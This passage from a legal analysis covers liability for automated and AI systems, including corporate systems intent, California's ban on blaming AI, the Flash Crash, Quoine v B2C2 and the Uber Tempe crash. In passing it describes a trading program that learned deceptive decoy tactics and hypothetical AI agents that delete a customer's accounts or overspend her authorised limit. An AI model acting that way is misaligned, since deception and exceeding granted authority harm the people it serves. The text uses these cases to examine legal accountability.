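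The Australian law professor Elise Bant argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that a company's state of mind shows in the systems it uses, including automated ones. She calls this "systems intentionality", and thinks courts are looking for that state of mind in the wrong place. She compares the company to a cook following a recipe. Anyone watching can tell that he means to bake a cake, even if a food processor beats the eggs and the helper who adds the flour secretly hopes the cake will fail.

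According to Bant, running a system is always deliberate, because systems exist for a purpose. A court should decide separately, from the system's design, whether the company intended a particular result. The court may assume that the company knew whatever it had to know for the system to work. If the company claims that the result was a mistake, it has to prove it. The court should also consider which steps the company left out, what default settings it chose and whether it corrected problems when they appeared. In Bant's view, a company intends a result if its system keeps producing that result and the company never changes the system.

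Bant's model had its most important test in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A training college had claimed about 54 million Australian dollars of public money for unwitting or unsuitable students, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*. It had removed two controls that protected students from exploitation. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* reports that all the judges held that the college had acted unconscionably, which Australian consumer law prohibits, and that its chief executive was liable as an accessory.

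Two of the seven judges, Gordon and Edelman, separately used reasoning like Bant's. Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Steward and Beech-Jones as supporters of Gordon's reasoning, though Bant says only that this is arguable for both. In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, published a few days after the judgment, Bant (2024) presented the systems approach as the High Court's finding, but her later article describes the endorsement as partial and limited to the issues in the case.

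Edelman's version is also narrower. He described systems that a company builds with the authority of its senior people, and Bant objects that this could bring back the search for a responsible individual. The chief executive in the case knew enough to be an accessory, so the case did not involve a company in which nobody knew what was going on. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant comes closer to that situation with a thought experiment about Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients based on averaged income figures. Ministers and officials claimed ignorance and mistake, but Bant sees a culpable state of mind in the organisation as a whole.

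Bant's model gives a sensible answer for Knight Capital. The firm's router did not work as designed, the firm lost a fortune as a result, and staff tried to stop the router the same morning, so Knight could easily prove a mistake. The trading program that taught itself to use decoys is a harder case. It worked as designed, because the firm had told it only to make money. In the first week, a court could fairly say that the firm intended profit but not deception. Each further week without a correction makes that explanation less convincing, even if no manager has read a report.

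This is the model's main attraction, because a firm could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant. It is also the main danger, because a court that treats long carelessness in monitoring software as intent could punish a firm for something worse than it did. Making a firm prove that it made a mistake is easier to defend in a claim for compensation than in a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything.

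English judges have not openly adopted the model. Cheong argues that they are already moving towards it in cases about parent companies, such as *Vedanta* and *Okpabi*, but those cases concern a duty to take care, which is very different from knowledge or intent. Cases in which an automated system was deceived are a closer parallel. Someone who sues for deceit must show that he relied on the false statement. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), about the Danish tax authority's litigation against Solo Capital, explains that a business whose system was deceived will struggle to show this unless it can prove that the system was built to rely on that particular information. In English law, a system's design is thus already evidence of what its owner relied on.

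### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had won by blaming the AI, so legislators were acting in advance. Its example of an attempt was *Moffatt*. The bill's supporters did not want to wait for a defendant to succeed. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor, pointed out in its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), that AI has no bank account or insurance, so blaming it would leave injured people with nothing. The institute also expected the ban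 to spare plaintiffs years of motions and appeals by wealthy defendants. It compared AI developers with the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog.

Comparing an AI system to a dog makes the law look stronger than it is. In California, a dog's owner generally has to pay for a bite even if she was careful and the dog had never bitten anyone before, but a person harmed by an AI system must still prove every element of an ordinary claim.

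The registered opponents, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the bill's aim but feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text expressly allows all three kinds of evidence, and the institute says that Senate amendments removed the opposition.

Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a customer's accounts while tidying her files, and she sues for negligence. The section bars the company from arguing that the agent did this by itself, but the company can still use much the same evidence of surprising behaviour to argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen the deletion. If the jury agrees, the customer loses. The section will therefore seldom help a plaintiff win a negligence claim that she would otherwise have lost.

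The statute should still prevent the company from presenting the agent's decision as an intervening cause, and prevent a jury from assigning part of the fault to the software. Under California law, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If a jury could assign 30% of the fault for $1 million of such damages to an AI system, the plaintiff could not collect that $300,000 from anyone. A court might well have rejected these arguments without the statute, but the plaintiff would have had to pay lawyers to answer them.

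England has no equivalent, so defendants there could still try the intervening-cause argument that the Law Commission anticipated. The Commission proposed no reforms in its July 2025 discussion paper, but it raised the possibility of giving AI systems some form of legal personality, which would allow a court to hold the system itself liable. It has since taken on narrower projects on product liability and automated decisions by public bodies.

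The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026, which emphasises the human decision to deploy AI, does not bind any court, but judges may follow it. In 2019 a judge followed the taskforce's earlier statement on cryptoassets within weeks of its publication.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

A decision to deploy software may be easy to find but hard to connect to the harm. Many firms had deployed trading programs on the afternoon of the Flash Crash, and investigators still disagree about which ones contributed to it. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC published the best-known chronology in a September 2010 report.

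| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency firms, which had been buying, start to sell as well, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
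| 2:45:28 | An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |

The disruption spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60% away from their pre-crash levels.

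The fund's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If other traders traded 20,000 contracts in that minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast firms then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 80,000, it would sell 7,200, even though no new buyers had appeared. The company had made a sale of similar size before, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. That time, it took more than five hours to sell as many contracts as this program sold in about 20 minutes.

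In 2010, the regulators said this program set off the crash. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange replied that the orders were genuine and made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran. The recovery is better evidence against the regulators' account, because the program kept selling for over five minutes while prices rose.

In 2015 American authorities said that Navinder Sarao had also contributed to the crash, by placing false sell orders that pushed down prices in the same market. By their own account, he had switched off his main program at about 2:40, five minutes before prices reached their lowest point. Yadav cites an analysis by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin that disputes whether he could have been a legal cause of the crash. His guilty plea did not settle that question, because spoofing, the practice of placing such false orders, is an offence whether or not the market crashes.

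Another explanation is that many ordinary programs, by reacting to one another, turned a steep fall into a crash. The five-second pause supports this view. It stopped machines from trading contracts with each other and gave buyers time to return, while the American economy can hardly have changed and the fund still had contracts to sell.

These explanations compete less in law than in economics, because a defendant's conduct does not have to be the only cause of a harm. Suppose, crudely, that the crash needed 100 units of selling pressure. If the fund supplied 60, Sarao 10 and everyone else 35, the total was 105, and removing any one of the three would have prevented the crash. If everyone else supplied 45, the total was 115 and would still have been 105 without Sarao. He would then not be a cause under the usual test, even though his conduct was the same. Nobody can measure the pressure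 accurately enough to know which case occurred.

### When nobody stepped in

The fund could also have blamed others for failing to intervene. A broker watching the program had about 13 minutes between the first sale and the pause, and could perhaps have stopped it. Defendants who create a danger often argue that someone else's failure to act was an intervening cause.

That argument fails if intervention would have come too late. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a nightwatchman who had been vomiting after drinking tea went to a casualty department, where the doctor on duty sent him away without seeing him. He died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The doctor had been careless, but the hospital was not liable, because nobody could have found the poison and given an antidote in time. The same reasoning applies to a machine whenever *O* is greater than *W*. If a machine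 does all its damage in two seconds and an operator needs ten to stop it, her failure to press the button did not cause the damage, even if she was asleep.

When someone had enough time to intervene, liability depends on who was responsible for preventing the harm. Under the usual American rule, a person who creates a danger remains liable even if somebody else could have prevented the harm, unless responsibility had clearly passed to that other person. In the English case *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a careless driver overturned his car in a tunnel. The police inspector in charge forgot to close the tunnel, then sent an officer back through it against the traffic, where a car hit him. The court held that the inspector's negligence had broken the chain of causation between the driver's mistake and the officer's injuries.

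A person's instant reaction rarely breaks the chain of causation. In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market. Two people in turn threw it away from themselves, and it exploded in Scott's face. The court held Shepherd liable because the other two had acted out of necessity and not as free agents. The trading programs that passed contracts around on 6 May 2010 seem somewhat similar to those two people, but the programs' owners had decided beforehand how they would react, so necessity is a weaker excuse for the owners.

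A court can also divide the loss when someone intervenes late. Suppose a developer's faulty agent wastes $200 of a customer's money every second. The customer's employee could have stopped it after ten minutes but ignored the alarm and let the agent run for an hour. The total loss is $720,000, of which $120,000 was unavoidable once the fault appeared. The employee's inaction was a cause of the other $600,000, and a court might make the customer bear some or all of that part. If the employee never had a realistic chance to stop the agent, the developer cannot blame her, but it might still blame the customer for relying on supervision that could not work.

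### States and their commanders

International law applies very different rules to a state and to the people who command its weapons. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, including its armed forces. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, apply this principle to autonomous cyber weapons. If a military command deploys one, the attack is an act of the state, whether a person or a program carried it out. They warn against relying instead on the rule for private groups, under which a state may escape responsibility even if it financed, equipped and planned the operation. An act can be attributed to a state without proof of intent, although some violations, such as genocide, require it.

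Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally liable for her forces' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures within her power.

A prosecutor might argue that a commander who knows what a weapon can do should have known what it would do. Malik and colleagues show that *Blaškić* does not support this argument. In that case, the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal required information that put the commander on notice of offences, and knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough. The words "should have known" in Article 28 are broader, so the argument remains possible, but a weapon acting at machine speed may produce no warning before the harm.

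Article 28 also assumes that someone under the commander has committed a crime, and a program cannot commit one. A prosecutor would probably do better to charge the commander for her own decision to use the weapon, but would then have to prove the state of mind the crime requires. That becomes easier after a first unlawful attack, because a commander who has read a report of it and sends out the same system the next day can no longer claim she had no warning.

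## Contracts made by machines and the power to undo them

People can often undo a sale, unlike an unlawful attack. When two programs make a bad contract too quickly for anyone to stop them, the losing side can still ask a court to set it aside, or ask an exchange or a bank to reverse the transaction.

Suppose a factory's stock program orders 1,000 bolts whenever fewer than 200 remain, and a supplier's program accepts any order at the list price. One night the factory's program sends an order and the supplier's program confirms it. The two companies now have a contract, although everyone at both is asleep. A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and courts generally judge these by what each side communicated, not by what anyone privately thought. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English judge Lord Denning similarly reasoned that a car park's owner makes an offer by having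 the ticket machine ready to take money, and the driver accepts by putting money in.

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model statute of 1999, "electronic agents" (programs that act without a person reviewing what they do) can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. The drafters' commentary explains that the intention required for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act.

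Getting out of such a contract is harder. If people could escape whenever they had privately made a mistake, nobody could rely on an agreement, so the law makes an exception mainly for mistakes that the other side knew about. In a 1939 English case, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when he meant per piece. The buyer must have realised this, so he could not hold the seller to the quoted price. When programs make the contract, nobody is thinking about the price at that moment, so a court has to decide whose knowledge to examine and at what time.

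### A price 250 times too high

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal knew of no earlier case that had applied this exception to algorithmic trading. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, supplying about 98% of the market-making orders, the standing offers that allow other customers to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 it changed the passwords for several systems but forgot to update its own trading program to match. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders for trades between bitcoin and ether, another cryptocurrency. Someone had also disabled the error messages that would have reported this.

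B2C2, another trading firm, used a program that calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders to read. He began with a very high figure, reduced it to 50 bitcoin for one ether, and settled on 10. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

By the night of 19 April, few offers remained. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092.5 bitcoin. The exchange did not check that customers could pay, and one of the two, a firm called Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

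At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued. Nobody could have stopped the trades as they happened, but Quoine's staff had six days beforehand to notice that their program had stopped placing orders.

Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement, posted on its website four weeks before the trades, that allowed it to cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". The courts held that this clause was not part of the contract because Quoine had not told its customers it was changing the terms. A properly announced clause with clearer wording might have avoided the dispute. Without one, Quoine had to argue that the trades were invalid because of a mistake.

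### What the programmer knew

In the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Judge Simon Thorley looked for the person whose knowledge explained what the program did. He reasoned that for a kitchen blender this is the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on, while for trading software it is the programmer, at the time he writes the relevant part. Thorley found that Boonen, B2C2's programmer, had chosen the fallback price mainly to protect the company if something unexpected happened. Boonen knew that an error might be one reason for a trade at that price, but he did not believe it was the only possible reason. Thorley concluded that the choice was opportunistic but not sinister.

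Thorley held Quoine liable for breach of contract and breach of trust. He did not order the company to return the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

On appeal, four of the five judges agreed with him about the contract but rejected the claim for breach of trust. Under Singapore law, a contract can be undone in two ways when only one side is mistaken. If the other side actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term, the contract is void, meaning it never existed. If the other side only ought to have known, but also behaved unconscionably, the contract is voidable, meaning a court can set it aside.

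The majority doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. Both programs had worked as designed and had produced the price. The customers had instead been wrong to assume that Quoine's exchange would work properly. The majority compared this to a buyer who accepts a seller's offer because a third person has lied to him. The sale stands if the seller didn't know about the lie.

B2C2 would have won even if there had been a relevant mistake. Under the majority's test, a court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The court considers his knowledge, and that of anyone running the program, from the time of programming until the programs make the contract. B2C2 could therefore have lost if Boonen had set the price to catch customers whose software had failed, or if he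 had learned on 18 April that Quoine's program was down, realised what might follow and left his own program running to profit. His email did not count against him, because he sent it after the trades.

This test is predictable but hard to satisfy. A programmer who carefully considers when someone might accept an absurd price is more likely to have guilty knowledge than one who never thinks about it, just as a firm that ignores its trading program's tactics is harder to convict of manipulation. The test also assumes a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Thorley expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". With an AI purchasing agent, the developer knows nothing about a particular purchase, and the user may not know how the agent will negotiate. A court could rely more on the majority's reference to the person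 running the program, since a deployer can learn from earlier transactions what the agent tends to do.

### What a reasonable trader would have thought

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that the contracts were not void but would have let Quoine set them aside. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts, whether during the trades or the next morning, and Boonen's email showed what that was. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and he did not accept that people who trade through them take the risk of every obvious malfunction.

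The majority thought it artificial to imagine a person reviewing the trades, because the parties had chosen to trade without such review and had not bargained for a right to check the results. Mance replied that people could also write clauses about misrepresentation or duress, but the law still helps those who have not done so. He added that the same breakdown could happen without carelessness, for instance if a mouse ate through a cable.

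Mance preferred a voidable contract to a void one because a court could then refuse to set the original sale aside if B2C2's program had resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer at a normal price. The program had resold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine cancelled the trades. B2C2 had not argued that this prevented a reversal, and Mance treated it as possibly relevant to damages. The resales still count against his view that reversal would have harmed nobody, because B2C2 might have had to replace about 1,000 bitcoin, and would have lost money if the price had risen since it sold them.

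His test works best when the error is enormous. Any trader would see that something had broken if a trade were priced at 250 times the market price, but traders could reasonably disagree about a price of 1.3 times the market price, because a thin market might explain it.

The majority's result has the advantage of leaving the loss with the company that could most easily have prevented it. Quoine could have updated the program, kept its error messages on, checked its customers' balances or announced a cancellation clause. But reversing the trades would mainly have deprived B2C2 of a windfall, while enforcing them cost someone more than 3,000 bitcoin. Mance's answer is fairer to the parties in this case, but the majority's gives exchanges a stronger reason to write clear rules before another dispute arises.

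### Statutory rules on errors

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives individuals a limited right to undo their own mistakes. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 on a supplier's website, and the website accepts the order without letting her check it. She can avoid the order if she reports the error promptly after learning of it, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and has not used or benefited from them. The supplier cannot remove this right by contract, but it can prevent the right from arising by adding a confirmation page.

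A customer can also lose the right to undo a transaction because the goods change in value. The drafters' commentary explains that she cannot undo it if returning what she received would no longer restore the other side's position. Information causes a similar problem, because she cannot give back the benefit of having read it.

Section 10 also has a rule for parties that have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. A factory and its supplier might agree, for example, that the supplier's program will repeat every quantity back before shipping. In other cases, including most errors between two programs, the Act leaves the outcome to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. *Quoine* would probably have raised the same questions in an American court.

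The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has tried to address such cases in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, which countries can enact as their own law. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes the system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the Model Law that the drafters considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind but left the matter to judges.

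Article 8 allows a party to disown an action if that party could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unexpected. The article applies to AI systems whose output varies as well as to deterministic programs. Unlike the majority's test in *Quoine*, it does not require the other party to have set out to exploit a mistake.

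Even so, Article 8 might not have saved Quoine. Its customers could plausibly have met the condition about their own expectations, but the judges' disagreement would have recurred over whether B2C2 could reasonably be expected to have known of the mistake while everyone was asleep. The article also applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and B2C2 would have pointed to the clause that made filled orders irreversible.

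If everybody knows that AI agents sometimes make strange purchases, a seller can argue that the user should have expected one. Accepting that argument would give users of the least predictable systems the least protection. UNCITRAL offers a partial answer. It records the view that an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action from the outset.

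The UN General Assembly recommended in December 2024 that all countries consider the Model Law favourably. More than 100 jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce, according to the UN Information Service (2024), but the Model Law has no comparable record yet. In May 2026 UNCITRAL (2026) took stock of six such texts, including the Model Law. Countries that enact the Model Law can leave out Article 8. Some of those who worked on the text thought a separate provision was unnecessary and might even interfere with national contract law.

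### Reversing a trade instead of stopping it

Exchanges and card networks have procedures that can undo a transaction faster than a lawsuit. Someone who had half a second to stop a trade may have half an hour to challenge it. A right to reverse therefore effectively lengthens *W* without slowing the machine, but only for losses that people can repair by returning money or goods.

| Right to reverse | Usual time limit | What the claimant has to show | Who bears the cost |
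|---|---|---|---|
| US exchange rules on clearly erroneous trades | 30 minutes after the trade | The price was too far from a reference price | The trader who gained from the error |
| US law on credit card billing errors | 60 days after the first statement showing the charge | The charge was unauthorised or wrong, or the goods did not arrive as agreed | Often the shop, under the card network's rules |
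| Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Promptly after learning of the error | She made the error herself, had no chance to correct it and kept no benefit | The shop, which takes the goods back |
| EU right to withdraw from an online purchase | 14 days after delivery | Nothing | The shop gives a refund, and the buyer usually pays for the return |

Exchanges use percentages to avoid Mance's problem of deciding what a reasonable trader would have thought. Under rules that American exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010, a trade in a single stock could be cancelled if its price was at least 3%, 5% or 10% away from the reference price, depending on how expensive the stock was. For an event involving 20 or more securities, the threshold was 30%. Because of that threshold, exchanges cancelled Knight Capital's trades in only six stocks in 2012, and the firm had to bear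 its losses on the rest.

A larger malfunction is harder to reverse because it usually involves more people who have acted on the prices. Suppose a trader sells 1,000 shares at a mistaken price of $60 and immediately buys 1,000 elsewhere at the true price of $40 so that she has shares to deliver. If the exchange cancels only the sale, she is left with shares she never wanted. If their price then falls to $36 before she can sell them, she loses $4,000 because of somebody else's error. A short deadline for requesting cancellation limits such losses, but it also excludes anyone who is slow to notice the error.

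Any fixed threshold also produces harsh results near the line. Under the 60% cut-off that exchanges applied to the Flash Crash, someone who sold a $100 share for $39 got it back, while someone who sold one for $41 lost $59.

A trade is much harder to reverse after final settlement, when the money and the asset have changed hands for good. American shares normally settle one business day after a trade, so an exchange that acts within an hour can cancel the trade before the shares and money change hands. Quoine's platform settled trades immediately, but customers' bitcoin balances were entries in a company database that Quoine could change. If B2C2 had withdrawn the bitcoin to its own wallet, Quoine would have needed B2C2's cooperation or a court order to get it back.

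Instant bank payments are also hard to undo. Through FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's service, the recipient gets the money within seconds and the payment is final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back but cannot simply take it. European law goes further and protects transfers in designated settlement systems even if a participant becomes insolvent, because undoing one payment could leave other banks unable to make theirs. Finality protects people who relied on a payment, at the expense of the person who made it by mistake.

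### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her card details and asks it to buy one pair of running shoes for less than $100. The agent buys four pairs at $140 each, leaving her with a $560 bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* asks whether users are responsible for such purchases and notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act suggests they can be valid.

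The Act helps the shop more than the customer. Section 14 recognises contracts that electronic agents make. Section 10 protects an individual from her own error in dealing with the other side's program, but here her own program made the error. The drafters' commentary treats a program's mistake as a system error, which usually leaves her with the ordinary law of mistake. That law is of little use to her, because the shop would see nothing suspicious in an order for four pairs of shoes at full price. A confirmation page would not have helped either, since the agent could have clicked through it before she saw it.

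She may do no better with her card company. American law treats a credit card charge as unauthorised if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. That definition covers a thief's use of a stolen card but not an AI agent's purchase, because the law does not regard the agent as a person and she gave it the card details herself. She could argue that her permission stopped at $100, but the shop would answer that it could not have known this. She also cannot complain that the goods were wrong, because the shop sent what the agent ordered.

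A customer in the European Union could return the shoes within 14 days, whoever had made the mistake. This right is the best remedy for a mistaken purchase because she does not have to prove what anyone knew. Since June 2026, EU rules have also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. But the right has exceptions, including custom-made goods and hotel rooms for particular dates, so she may lose more money if an agent books a room for the wrong weekend than if it buys the wrong shoes.

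If the purchase stands, the customer can try to recover her loss from the company that supplied the agent. The Model Law does not affect such claims. She would have to rely on her contract with the company, which may limit its liability, or prove that the company was careless.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary browser, while Perplexity argued that a user's agent should have the same permissions as the user. The dispute is about access to shops rather than mistaken purchases, but whether an agent identifies itself also matters to the law of mistake. A shop that cannot tell it is dealing with an agent has less reason to suspect an agent's error.

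A shop would have more reason to question an order if it could see the customer's instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates" to record what a user has authorised, including limits on price. If the shop had received a mandate for one pair of shoes under $100, it could hardly claim it had no reason to question an order for four pairs at $140. The customer would then have a good argument under Article 8 for refusing to pay. The mandate would not help her if the agent had bought one pair for $95 in the wrong size, unless the mandate specified her size.

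## Drivers who are told to take over

A car crash can't be reversed the way an exchange can reverse a trade, so traffic law has to decide what a person should have done in the seconds before it. That depends on what the person in the driver's seat had agreed to do. With supervised automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road at all times and correct the car when necessary. The UN rules for these systems, published on EUR-Lex, place them at level 2 on the driving automation scale of SAE, an engineering body. Conditional automation, which the takeover experiments studied, is level 3, and the driver may look away until the car prompts her to take over.

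Suppose a car fails to detect a lorry stopped ahead. If the driver was required to supervise the car, she should have seen the lorry herself, whether or not the car warned her. If the automation was conditional, she was allowed to be reading, and a court would have to consider whether the car requested a takeover, how long it gave her and what she did next.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, worked out the sequence of events from the car's data and video. The timings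 below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
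| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that will stay out of its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back from braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Watching the road |
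| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The car detected Herzberg early but never identified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked across the road. Uber also had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

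Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. Once the system recognised an emergency, it waited one second, during which it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It gave the operator no signal that this second had begun. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

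Uber's design left the worst emergencies to the operator. In this crash, the car alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a third of the fastest average response time in the takeover experiments.

Someone watching the road would have had much longer to react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the point of collision. From then on, an attentive driver should have seen Herzberg under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that the driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. A driver who took 2.72 seconds, the average in the experiments, could not have relied on stopping in time. But at the braking force that police measured on that road, the car would have slowed to roughly 15 mph by the point where it hit Herzberg, and she might have been out of its way by then.

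### Whether Vasquez was a "moral crumple zone"

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds along the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this.

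Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator, Vasquez, could still face charges, MIT Technology Review reported. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

A driver who is told to take over may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system can likewise absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot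 disconnected, and the pilots mishandled an aircraft that they suddenly had to fly themselves.

In Tempe, the blame fell much as Elish would predict. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although she had not chosen the software, the one-second delay or the number of people in the car. But she had more control over the outcome than the concept assumes. Uber had trained her for three weeks, she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and her job was to watch the road, which she could do without a warning from the car. People would have little sympathy for a bus driver who killed someone while playing a television programme at the wheel.

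The usual reply is that a bus driver has to steer, which keeps his eyes on the road, while Vasquez had to monitor a machine that nearly always worked. The NTSB cited research showing that people who monitor a machine are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Uber recorded its operators with a camera in the car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It had also removed the second operator from each car. Uber rewarded Vasquez for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, which it judged on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

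This reply is a better excuse for an operator whose mind wanders than for one who watches a television programme. But it is a strong argument against Uber, because a company that can expect some of its operators to lose attention has to plan for it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre's test with a dummy supported the same conclusion. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together.

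Vasquez and Uber could therefore both have been at fault, and the concept of a moral crumple zone is most useful for explaining why only one of them faced a criminal court. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. No jury ever compared the two. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, and the criminal case concerned only what Vasquez had done. (The family could not have relied on the NTSB's findings anyway, since a federal statute bars its reports from lawsuits for damages.)

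### Autopilot's last second

Tesla's Autopilot is also supervised automation, but Tesla sells it to ordinary drivers, who have no employer to train or watch them. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, widened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles and trucks displaying warning signs. It had found 16 such crashes, which injured 15 people and killed one. Fortune (2022) reported that Autopilot had given up control, on average, less than a second before impact. Most of the cars had warned their drivers of a collision just before it happened, and automatic emergency braking had at least slowed about half of the cars.

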